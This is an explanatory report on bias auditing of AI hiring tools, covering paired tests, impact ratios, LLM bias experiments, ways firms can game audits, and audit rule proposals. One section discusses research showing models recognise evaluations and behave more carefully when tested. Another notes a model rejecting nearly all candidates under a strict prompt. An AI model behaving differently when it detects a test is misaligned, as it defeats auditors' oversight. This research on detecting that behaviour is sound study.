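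### Passing one test and failing the other

A tool can pass a paired test and fail on its impact ratio, or the reverse, because a paired test measures whether the tool responds to a signal of group membership, while an impact ratio measures how real groups fare, whatever the reason.

Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants apply for a job. The tool ignores names but favours people who have done an unpaid internship, which more of the white applicants could afford. It advances 70% of those with an internship and 20% of those without one.

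| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| With an internship | 400 | 200 |
| Advanced with an internship | 280 | 140 |
| Advanced without an internship | 120 | 160 |
| Total advanced | 400 (40%) | 300 (30%) |

The impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. In the paired test, the auditor submits all 2,000 résumés twice, once under a white name and once under a Black name. The same 700 advance both times, so the gap is zero. As with the electricians' licence, neither test can show whether the internship matters for the job.

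Suppose 500 of the white applicants and 600 of the Black applicants are qualified. A different tool advances every qualified white applicant but rejects 100 of the qualified Black applicants because of their names. It advances 500 people from each group, so the impact ratio is 1.0. A paired test would detect the discrimination, because those 100 résumés would advance if the names were changed to white ones.

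Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, ran both tests on the same applicants. They obtained applications to a Texas school district through a public records request and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. GPT-3.5 rated each applicant from 1 to 5. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signals barely changed the impact ratios. A statistical model could still predict race and sex quite accurately from the redacted applications.

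Correcting the decisions that depend directly on group membership may not remove a disparity either. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, recalculated each decision as if the person belonged to the advantaged group. Correcting the decisions that changed raised the impact ratio substantially, but it did not reach parity because features such as education also differed between groups. The data concerned incomes and reoffending, not hiring, but the same would happen with the internship.

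### The first experiments

For their paired test, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each teaching application, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

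Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found nearly the opposite. They tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. They put 120 names on more than 500 résumés and selected the résumés closest to each job description. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and female names in only 11.1%. These figures measure how often the models favoured a group, not by how much. The race favoured in most tests could also change depending on how names were matched for frequency, so part of the result may reflect how common a name is.

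Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that a simple instruction not to discriminate, which had seemed to eliminate bias in experiments, could fail under more realistic conditions. They gave models real résumés with changed names and added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All of these gaps favoured Black candidates. The models also favoured women, though generally by less.

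Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used an older version of Claude because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. An auditor who tested the model without the employer's instructions could have missed the bias.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and found no mention of race or sex in its reasoning. They reduced the gaps in four downloadable models to under 2.5 points by altering the models' internal representations of race and sex. An employer that uses a model only through a vendor's service cannot make that change itself.

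### Whether newer models behave alike

Gao and colleagues tested models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Only GPT-3.5 significantly favoured white or male names. The table gives the advantage in percentage points for five of the models.

| Model | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | White names, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | Women, 5.80 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Black names, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
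| Gemma 4 31B | Black names, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one older model. Gaebler and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5, possibly in a different version, favoured women and minority candidates for teaching jobs. The direction of bias therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model's age.

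The newer pattern may come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on invented candidates in 177 occupations. Models with this training chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten pairs of models that differed only in this training, it made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates.

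None of these average gaps would fail the four-fifths rule, since choosing women 13% more often gives men an impact ratio of 0.88. In the field experiments that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, human employers did worse on race and disability, giving Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white candidates, and disabled candidates 41% fewer than others. But disability, which New York's audits leave out, is the only one of the three traits on which the models discriminated in the traditional direction.

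Two experiments from autumn 2026 suggest that recent models respond little to names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested two downloadable models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, and three commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. In yes-or-no shortlisting, the gap was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.2. The models shortlisted 56% of candidates, so even a half-point gap would mean an impact ratio of about 0.99.

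*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of names or stated demographics on average scores or ranks from GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. It found small effects in JEV, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. The largest was 0.37 points on a 100-point scale, favouring candidates whose résumés stated an African origin over those from North America.

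Other experiments from 2026 found the traditional bias in favor of men in different tasks. Keita and colleagues asked five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Estimates for the male versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average than for the female versions. The two versions also differed in descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers gave both versions the same wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert.

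In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) removed names from résumés set in Singapore but left in languages, hobbies and volunteering. Across 18 models, signals associated with Chinese and white men gave candidates an advantage.

The small gaps in the newest models are encouraging, but those experiments used short, standard prompts or fixed scoring criteria. No one has yet shown that the gaps in these models stay small when an employer adds the kind of context that Karvonen and Marks used. An auditor therefore needs to test the model with the employer's actual prompt, job descriptions and cut-off.

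### Names and invented résumés

A name is an imperfect signal of race because it can also suggest a person's social class, education or nationality. Gaebler and colleagues checked whether their models could identify the intended race and sex, and agreement exceeded 90% in most cases. This shows that the models could usually recognize the intended race and sex, but not that they responded only to those traits.

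A bias test can give different results depending on how it signals race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including GPT-5.2, on requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The user's race was signalled through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. The models' responses shifted in nearly the same way for different races signalled by the same type of cue (a correlation of 0.98), but less similarly for the same race signalled by different types of cue (0.66). In legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared biased in favour of Black users with some cues and against them with others.

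A test that changes only names can pass a model that reacts to a hobby or a college. When Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network, several models favoured candidates affiliated with historically Black universities over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. An auditor could vary several signals, but a college or club may also reflect a candidate's qualifications, which makes any difference in results harder to interpret.

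Invented résumés can also lack the career changes, poor formatting and hints about a person's background found in real applications. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision, and Gao and colleagues gave models short structured profiles instead of ordinary documents. Changing the names on an employer's own past applications, as Gaebler and colleagues did, makes the test more realistic, but the auditor has to remove other details that would contradict the new identity and so loses some of the signals a real applicant would send.

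### Order and random variation

The format of the question can make a model appear biased. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports 41,717 comparisons in which a model had to choose between two résumés. The selection-rate ratio was 0.39, but this came from the forced choice and the order of the candidates, not from bias. For example, a model that always picks the first of two identical résumés will have a ratio of 0.43 if the auditor lists the white name first in 70 of 100 pairs. The auditor can avoid this by showing every pair in both orders and allowing ties. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and still found that being listed first helped a candidate about as much as the largest demographic effect they measured.

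Random variation can also hide a real bias. Ul Haq and colleagues ran each model seven times on the same 572 résumés. On average, a single run of GPT-6 Luna left out 30% of the candidates whose average scores put them in the top five, and a run of GPT-6.1 Sol left out 18%. Ties at the cut-off caused part of this instability. Changing a name or adding a demographic label altered the shortlists about as much as rerunning the model did, or less, so a single run could not distinguish a small bias from random variation.

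Suppose a model rejects 10 of 1,000 résumés only when they carry a Black name, and otherwise decides consistently. Then *b*, the number of pairs in which it rejects only the copy with the Black name, is 10, and *c*, the number in which it rejects only the other copy, is 0. McNemar's statistic is 8.1, which is significant. If the model also produces random differences in another 100 pairs, split evenly in both directions, *b* rises to 60 and *c* to 50. The statistic falls to 0.7, which is not significant, so the auditor misses the bias. Running each copy several times and averaging the results would make the bias easier to detect.

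This instability is a problem for applicants even without bias, because a candidate's place on the shortlist can depend on which run the employer used. An impact ratio would not show it, since random changes affect every group.

### Models that recognize a test

A paired test relies on a model behaving the same way in the test as it does in real work. Earlier research cited by Vohra and Ravikiran found that models often detect when they are being evaluated and behave more carefully when a prompt resembles a benchmark.

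The two researchers looked for the same problem in their own hiring, lending and triage tests. They showed models one profile under four names and later asked what the request was for. The models called it a fairness or bias test nearly every time, and they ranked all four candidates equally every time. They also gave equal rankings when the four copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may be the sensible answer for otherwise identical applications rather than a result of the models recognising a test.

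The researchers then hid the test by giving the four candidates different qualifications and balancing the names across many sets. When asked an open-ended question about the purpose of these sets, the models identified only 2% as fairness tests. When the question was multiple choice, they picked the fairness answer 70% of the time, but they did so just as often for sets with no racial comparison, so the listed answers probably prompted that choice.

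The hidden tests still showed no significant preference by race, which makes it less likely that Vohra and Ravikiran's results arose because the models recognized the tests. In the hiring test, a larger follow-up ruled out a penalty as large as the one earlier research on charitable aid had reported. The lending and triage tests were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size. An auditor can make a paired test harder to recognize by submitting the two copies separately, among the employer's ordinary applications.

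## How a tool can pass without becoming fairer

Vendors and employers know in advance which statistic an auditor will calculate, so they can build and test a tool to score well on it. New York sets no pass mark, but an impact ratio below 0.8 looks bad and may invite a lawsuit, so 0.8 becomes a target anyway. A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to hit a particular value, a danger economists call Goodhart's law.

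Raghavan and Kim point out that courts and developers use the ratio differently. A court applies it to an employer's past decisions to determine whether the employer should have to justify them. A developer uses it to choose between versions of a tool before any of them is used, and can raise the ratio without finding out why the groups differed.

### Building a tool to meet the ratio

After building a model, developers often compare selection rates across groups. If they find a significant gap, they remove the data that contributes to it, rebuild the model, and repeat until it passes. Firms describe this as a good-faith effort to avoid discrimination. Raghavan and Kim add that the practice may help firms avoid lawsuits, since a rejected applicant will struggle to start a case against a tool that selects from each group at similar rates.

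Removing data can make a tool fairer, for example if the model penalized career breaks that have no bearing on the job. It can also make the model worse at judging one group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the vendor finds that most of the gap comes from a professional certificate that fewer women hold. When the vendor removes the certificate, the model loses its best evidence about women's skills, but it still has much the same information about men from their work histories.

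| Version | Men advanced (qualified) | Women advanced (qualified) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the certificate | 50 (40) | 35 (28) | 0.70 |
| Without it | 50 (40) | 42 (25) | 0.84 |

The ratio now exceeds 0.8, but three fewer qualified women advance. In the extreme case, a tool that picks people at random will pass in any large sample, even though it predicts nothing.

Software can also run this search, by looking for the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.8. Work psychologists have long weighed a test's adverse impact against its validity, but they used their own judgement. A developer who leaves the choice to software may not know which alternatives it rejected. The resulting model might rely heavily on where candidates studied, unless the developer thought to rule that out.

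A regulator can detect this problem by comparing the model's accuracy for each group before and after the change. Developers usually have the data for this, because they train models on people whose later performance they know. But a fall in measured accuracy doesn't prove that the model got worse. If supervisors underrated women, a model that stops reproducing the supervisors' ratings will appear less accurate even though it has improved.

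### Moving the cut-off

An employer can also get a tool to pass without changing its scores, by choosing a cut-off at which the groups' selection rates are similar.

| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 10 |
| Middle | 20 | 35 |
| Low | 50 | 55 |

If only the high band advances, the impact ratio for women is 0.33. If the middle band advances too, 50 men and 45 women advance and the ratio is 0.90. But if the employer has time for only 40 interviews and works down the ranking, it will interview 30 men and 10 women, just as it would have with the higher cut-off.

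The warning sign is a cut-off that admits far more people than the employer will consider, followed by a stage that uses the same scores. Lowering the cut-off helps women if the later stage ignores the scores. An employer that picked 40 of the 95 at random would interview about 21 men and 19 women.

New York's median formula removes this choice for tools that only produce scores. Vendors also know from the formula that the auditor will compare the groups at only one point, the median, so a vendor could even out the scores there and nowhere else.

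### Trying samples until one passes

*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term "discrimination hacking", or d-hacking, for picking a model because it looks fair on a particular sample. The name is based on p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until something is statistically significant. A firm can d-hack by accident if it tests many models and trusts the best result.

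To demonstrate the problem, researchers trained four types of model on Boston mortgage records, using software meant to equalize the rates of favourable predictions for men and women. They repeated this ten times, each time randomly splitting the records into training and test sets. The table gives the gap between the rates for men and women in percentage points.

| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on the division that most favoured logistic regression |
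|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression had about twice the average gap of the other models. But a firm that reported only the ratio in the last column could present that model as the fairest of the four.

The same thing can happen with an impact ratio. Suppose a tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women in the long run, a true ratio of 0.70. In a sample of 100 men and 100 women, chance will lift the ratio to 0.8 or more about 30% of the time. If the firm tries five independent samples, the chance that at least one passes is:

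> 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 1 − 0.168 = 0.83, or 83%

If the auditor instead combined all five samples into one, the tool would pass only about 11% of the time.

Repeated attempts also make a pass less informative. A tool that advances 30% of both groups passes a single test of this size about 70% of the time. If half of all tools are like this one and half are like the biased one, 70% of the tools that pass on a single attempt treat the groups alike. If every firm reports the best of five attempts, nearly all the unbiased tools pass, but so do 83% of the biased ones. The share of passing tools that treat the groups alike then falls to 55%, barely more than the 50% among all tools.

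Real samples are often not independent. Two 12-month windows that start a month apart share most of their applicants, so trying both gains a firm little. Samples from different regions, years or employers overlap less, so trying several gains it more. Larger samples make a biased tool less likely to pass. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the biased tool passes about 4% of the time on one attempt and 19% of the time if the firm can pick the best of five independent samples.

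### Choosing whom to count

The mix of applicants in the audit data affects the ratio of selection rates even when chance plays no part. Raghavan and Kim warn that a firm worried about one group's selection rate could add more qualified members of that group to its data. Suppose a tool advances 60% of applicants with a degree and 20% of those without. If half of the men and a quarter of the women who actually apply have degrees, the tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, a ratio of 0.75. If 40% of the women in the audit data have degrees and the men are unchanged, the ratio rises to 0.90. The audit data could contain the same proportion of women as the real applicant pool and still mislead, so a regulator needs to compare qualifications as well as demographics.

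A firm may also prefer a small data set if the audit tests for statistical significance, because a small sample is less likely to produce a significant gap.

Some tools have no obvious pool of applicants. When software searches a recruitment platform and recommends ten people, the ratio can depend on whether the auditor compares them with everyone on the platform, with people in the same industry, or only with people with suitable qualifications.

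The result also depends on how the auditor defines groups. Suppose a tool advances 40% of white applicants, 50% of Asian applicants and 30% of Black applicants, with equal numbers of Asian and Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants, relative to the Asian rate, is 0.60. If the auditor combines Asian and Black applicants into one group, that group's rate is 40%, the same as the white rate, and the ratio is 1.0.

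Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, examined such choices with models that predict who has public health insurance in the United States. They merged or separated the minority groups, kept or dropped small groups, and tested on one of seven sets of people, such as residents of Los Angeles or everyone except non-citizens, which gave them 28 ways to evaluate each model. They found that these choices could produce very different results for the same model, although they measured differences in error rates, not selection rates. New York's rule limits these choices by fixing the racial categories, but auditors may still leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

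Merging jobs or stages of hiring can hide a gap in the same way. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. At the shortlisting stage, the ratio was 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs. The case shows that the ratio can depend heavily on which stage is measured, but it is not evidence that anyone chose the flattering figure on purpose.

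A company that compares auditors before hiring one can choose among their methods. It could also show its auditor a different system from the one it uses.

### Evidence from real audits

Most of this evidence shows only what is possible. The experiments used public data on mortgages and health insurance, and the hiring examples are invented. The practice of rebuilding a model until it passes is better documented, because the evidence for it comes from research on how developers work.

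The New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected show that firms have enough freedom over data and cut-offs to choose a favorable result, but they do not show that any firm tried several options and kept the best. The closest evidence that firms do this comes from auditors, who described clients responding to a bad result by suggesting that they had sent the wrong data.

The many published ratios below 0.8 are evidence against widespread gaming. But firms do not have to disclose their unpublished attempts, so the audits cannot show how common gaming is.

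### When a search makes a tool fairer

Trying many models and keeping the one with the smallest gap is also a standard way to improve a tool. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that when a system has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less disparate impact almost always exists, and that firms should have a duty to look for it. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024), Gillis, Meursault and Ustun developed a method that searches for such models in consumer finance while keeping error rates within fixed limits. Raghavan and Kim criticize the four-fifths rule but count the pressure to search for such models as one of its benefits.

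Testing a model on data that was not used to build or choose it distinguishes improvement from gaming. Suppose a firm trains ten models and measures each one's gap in selection rates with a typical error of 3 percentage points. The true gap might be 10 points for all ten models, or the true gaps might themselves vary around 10, typically by 3 points.

| True gaps | Smallest gap found in the search | Same model's average gap on fresh data |
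|---|---|---|
| All 10 points | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| Vary around 10 points | 3.5 | 6.7 |

Both searches seem to succeed. On fresh data, the first firm's improvement disappears because the firm had only picked the luckiest measurement. The second firm keeps half of its apparent improvement, and its tool is fairer.

A firm cannot show that its tool has become fairer by testing it on data the firm has already seen. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove that if no two applicants are identical, it is always possible to construct a rule with perfect accuracy on one data set and no gap between groups on another. Such a rule can simply be a list of whom to select, so it would be useless for new applicants.

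The researchers also tested a good-faith search for a fairer model. They trained up to 100 models to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, picked the one with the smallest gap, and measured it on data they had set aside. Its gap was between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average model's. The search made predictions more useful for random forests but less useful for logistic regression. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was small to begin with, it produced no reliable improvement.

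Hiring tools have been tested this way less often. *Game based assessments of cognitive ability in recruitment* describes a game whose developers adjusted its scoring to reduce group differences. The differences stayed within accepted ranges in a separate sample, but those applicants came from the same region and sought similar jobs.

Fresh data also has to come from the people the tool will assess. In another of the *D-Hacking* experiments, models trained and tested on records from Boston's Suffolk County had larger gaps when applied to a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 percentage points. The random forest had the smallest gap in the county, at 1.0 point, but its gap in the rural area was 5.9 points, larger than the support vector machine's 2.7.

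Besides testing on fresh data, an honest firm can commit to its analyses in advance. If it names the period, groups, cut-off and measure before seeing any results, it cannot choose them for the ratio they produce. It can also decide beforehand when to stop searching for a less discriminatory model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule in which the firm decides how large an expected improvement would justify the cost of training another model, and stops once further improvement is unlikely to be that large.

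Under the paper's formula, a firm that has trained 100 models can be 95% confident that the next one has at most a 7% chance of beating the best so far. If the smallest gap so far is 5 points, the next model can't improve on it by more than 5, so the expected improvement is at most about 0.4 points. In the paper's experiments on public data, 60 models were enough to reduce the benefit of each new one to hundredths of a percent.

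Finally, the firm can report every attempt. A reader will interpret one pass in five attempts very differently from a single reported pass. But a regulator should expect the record of an honest search to include rejected models that later turn out to be fairer. When Laufer and colleagues retrained random forests on resampled income data, the model they chose had the smallest gap on unseen data only 37% of the time. Penalizing firms when a rejected model turns out to be fairer would give them a reason to search less or to keep no record of what they tried.

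## How to write an audit rule that resists gaming

New York City's rule specifies how to calculate an impact ratio but leaves employers to decide whether the law covers them, which records to use and which auditor to hire. It also does little to stop them from keeping a bad result private. A new rule can remove most of these choices, and two research teams have published detailed advice on how to do this.

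### Two sets of proposals

Raghavan and Kim focus on what an audit should measure. They want firms to test a model against the developer's performance data before anyone uses it, and to add three measures to the comparison of selection rates:

- Predictive validity is how accurate the model's predictions are. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, it includes precision (the share of accepted people who are suitable) and recall (the share of suitable people whom the tool accepts).
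- Differential validity is the difference in accuracy between groups. In the earlier example of a tool that advanced 40 men and 40 women, precision is 90% for men and 50% for women, and recall is 72% and 40%.
- Subgroup calibration is whether a score means the same thing for each group. If 60% of the men and 75% of the women who score 70 go on to do the job well, the tool underrates women.

All three can mislead if the performance data reflect biased ratings, so Raghavan and Kim ask firms to document how they defined good performance. They also suggest checking whether the best model for one group differs sharply from the best model for another, which can be a sign of biased ratings. A vendor that builds its tool on a general-purpose language model may have no performance data and would have to collect some, for instance by giving applicants a work task.

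Gerchick and colleagues focus on how audits reach the public and who checks them. They make ten recommendations for future laws:

1. Employers should file every audit with the enforcement agency, which should publish them all in one place. Employers should also post them at a standard web address.
2. Employers should keep old audits online when they post new ones.
3. Audits should be machine-readable and accessible to people with disabilities, and should give the tool's version number, its date of first use and the period the data cover.
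4. Audits should cover more groups, with age, disability and pregnancy among the traits considered.
5. Auditors should have more access to the tools.
6. Audits should report results for applicants of unknown race or sex, and show how far the missing data could change the ratios.
7. Auditors should explain how they combined and filtered the data, and measure disparities across the whole range of scores.
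8. Auditors should give an overall verdict, following published guidelines.
9. Employers should disclose who reviewed the results and how they decide what to do about them.
10. The agency should monitor compliance and impose clear penalties, and employers should register a compliant audit before they use a tool.

The two lists overlap little, and a rule could adopt most of both. Gerchick and colleagues do not ask for evidence that a tool predicts performance, and Raghavan and Kim leave open whether the firm, an outside auditor or the regulator should do the testing.

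Raghavan and Kim warn that no set of tests can guarantee that a model will not discriminate, but a verdict of "passed" suggests to readers that one has. A rule can avoid this by limiting the verdict to whether the auditor had complete data and followed the required method. Raghavan and Kim also doubt that anyone can fully standardize audits, because employers and tools vary so much. A rule can still require a standard form, as long as the form has room to explain unusual choices.

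### Scope

New York's definition depends on how much weight an employer gives the tool, which the employer controls and outsiders cannot see. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes two newer sets of rules that define scope differently. California's privacy rules apply when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Colorado's new law applies when the output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome.

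Colorado's approach suits an audit rule better, because recruiters take part in most hiring decisions and California's test would exclude many of the tools they rely on. A drafter could go a step further and define scope by function:

> This rule covers any software that scores, ranks, filters or recommends applicants, if a person or another system receives its output before deciding whom to advance.

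This wording covers both trained models and formulas whose weights a manager set by hand. An employer that thinks its tool has no influence could try to prove it by hiding the scores from recruiters for a random half of applicants. If recruiters who see the scores advance 30% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers, while recruiters who don't see them advance 21% and 19%, the scores are clearly influencing decisions, whatever weight the employer assigned to them.

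Businesses will object that this definition is too broad. Colorado's draft rules contain a presumption that a tool materially influences decisions, and the US Chamber of Commerce has asked the state to narrow that presumption (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Small employers have a fair concern about cost. A rule could require only registration, not an audit, for tools that assess fewer than, say, 1,000 applicants a year, since an audit of so few people would miss most disparities.

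### Registration before use

Before using a covered tool, an employer should send the agency a short form naming the tool, its vendor and version, the jobs it will be used for and the date of first use. An employer that claims an exemption should register the claim and the reason for it. The agency could then see which audits are missing, which it cannot do under null compliance. If 500 employers register covered tools and 430 file their audits on time, the agency has 70 employers to contact.

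Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. The law does not cover some of that software, and some of those companies may not hire in New York, so the gap does not measure non-compliance. With a register, the city could find out how much of the gap is lawful.

An employer that ignores the audit duty may ignore the register too. Vendors can help because they know who their customers are. If a vendor reports 900 customers that hire in the city and only 500 have registered, the agency can ask the other 400 why. Vendors will object to disclosing their customer lists, so the agency should keep the lists confidential. If the agency lacks authority over vendors based elsewhere, the rule could forbid employers to use a tool whose vendor does not report.

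Gerchick and colleagues would require a compliant audit before an employer uses a tool. They point to the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, a public register of audits of organizations that spend federal grants, as a model. But a new tool has no decisions about real applicants to audit, so the employer could register it provisionally with the results of a paired test and file an audit of real decisions a year later.

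### Data from the employer's own use

An audit should cover every applicant the tool assessed for the employer in the past 12 months. The employer then can't choose a favourable period or use data pooled from other companies to mask its own results. The auditor should compare the number of applicants in the audit with the number in the tool's log. If the log shows 12,400 and the audit covers 9,100, the report has to explain why the other 3,300 were left out.

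Small employers will object that their samples are too small. They could add a result pooled across employers, provided the auditor compares groups within each employer before combining the results. Where an employer has no usable records, the auditor should run realistic applications through the tool. The rule should explicitly ban randomly generated scores.

Raghavan and Kim explain why it is impractical for the regulator to run every tool on the same set of test applicants. A model that assesses recorded interviews needs recorded interviews, and one that scores a questionnaire needs answers to that questionnaire, so the regulator would have to collect new data for almost every tool.

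The employer should ask all applicants for their race, sex and age when they apply, let them decline to answer, and keep the answers from recruiters. This clause is the most exposed to a legal challenge because the federal government objects to classifying people by race.

### Figures at the cut-off in use

The employer knows which cut-off it used, so reporting the ratio there costs little more than reporting it at the median. An entry in the published table might look like this:

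| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Résumé scorer, version 4.2 |
| Applications received | January to December |
| Share of applicants who advanced | 10.2% |
| Men who advanced | 240 of 2,000 (12.0%) |
| Women who advanced | 120 of 1,500 (8.0%) |
| Applicants of unknown sex who advanced | 27 of 300 (9.0%) |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.67 |
| 95% interval | 0.54 to 0.82 |
| Range that missing data allow | 0.51 to 0.91 |

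The last row assumes that all the unknown applicants are men or women and assigns them in the two most extreme ways. At one extreme, the 273 who did not advance are women and the 27 who did are men. At the other, the 273 are men and the 27 are women. The ratio stays below 1 in both cases, so the missing data cannot explain the gap. The 95% interval accounts for chance but not missing data, so the table needs both ranges.

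Gerchick and colleagues want audits to report disparities at every point in the range of scores, because employers change their cut-offs. A graph of the impact ratio at each cut-off would show this. The employer can report the share of applicants who advanced instead of the cut-off score, which answers the objection that publishing the score would help applicants game the tool.

### Analyses fixed in advance

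A firm that tries five samples and reports the best can make a biased tool look fair. The usual remedy is to file a plan before the analysis, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. The plan would name the groups, the cut-offs, the rules for excluding records and the method for combining jobs.

An audit plan does little to prevent gaming if the firm already has the data, because the firm can run every version of the audit in private and then file the plan that gives the best-looking result. The plan should therefore cover applications that have not arrived yet. An employer would file it in January for the coming year's applicants, and the agency's timestamp would show that it was filed before the data existed.

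Plans sometimes turn out to be wrong, as when an employer closes a department or discovers that its software recorded a field incorrectly. The auditor should be free to depart from the plan, but should report the result under the original plan next to the new one and explain the change. Raghavan and Kim ask firms to at least document and disclose the choices they made in an audit. The plan might take a few pages, and most of it would carry over from year to year.

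### Version numbers and new audits

Gerchick and colleagues found it hard to interpret changes between the 2023 and 2024 audits of the same tool because, without a version number, they could not tell whether the tool had changed. Recording the version with every decision would solve that problem. Deciding when a change is big enough to need a new audit is harder. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial" modification, but people can disagree about which changes are substantial.

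A more objective test is to run 1,000 stored applications through the old and new versions and count the decisions that differ. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the vendor should run the old version twice. If the old version's two runs differ on 20 applications, and the new version differs from the old one on 90, the update has changed far more decisions than random variation would. A rule could require a new audit when the difference between those two counts is more than 5% of applications, or when any large group's selection rate moves by more than a few percentage points. Both thresholds are arbitrary, and a regulator should adjust them after a year or two of results.

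For the new audit, the auditor can rerun the past year's applications through the new version and calculate the ratios the same week, without waiting for new applicants. Most small updates would pass the first test, which addresses the objection vendors will raise that they update their software constantly. The main burden is keeping old versions and old applications, and the applications need strong privacy protection.

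### What the auditor can see

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, for several practical reasons. The vendor does not have to reveal its code, and auditors can use the same test after the vendor changes the model. They can also check how the tool would treat people who have not yet applied. However, black-box testing cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

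Gerchick and colleagues would give auditors more access where possible. They mention an arrangement in which auditors run any test they like on a model through a remote connection, without seeing its confidential parameters. For most hiring tools, auditors could check an impact ratio with black-box access and the right to copy records directly from the tool's log, so that the client can't remove any first. If a vendor refuses access, the rule should bar employers from using its tool.

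Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators test their AI models before release, and have reported some of the findings in the documents they publish with new models. Two of these evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, have also published their own reports. Companies with very valuable secrets can evidently let outsiders in, which weakens hiring vendors' claim that they cannot. But these companies chose their evaluators. A regulator should set the terms of access and publication itself, for example by allowing a delay of no more than 30 days and no redaction of counts or ratios.

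### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Heavily polluting factories there must hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

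The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work. Other factories paid about $480 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
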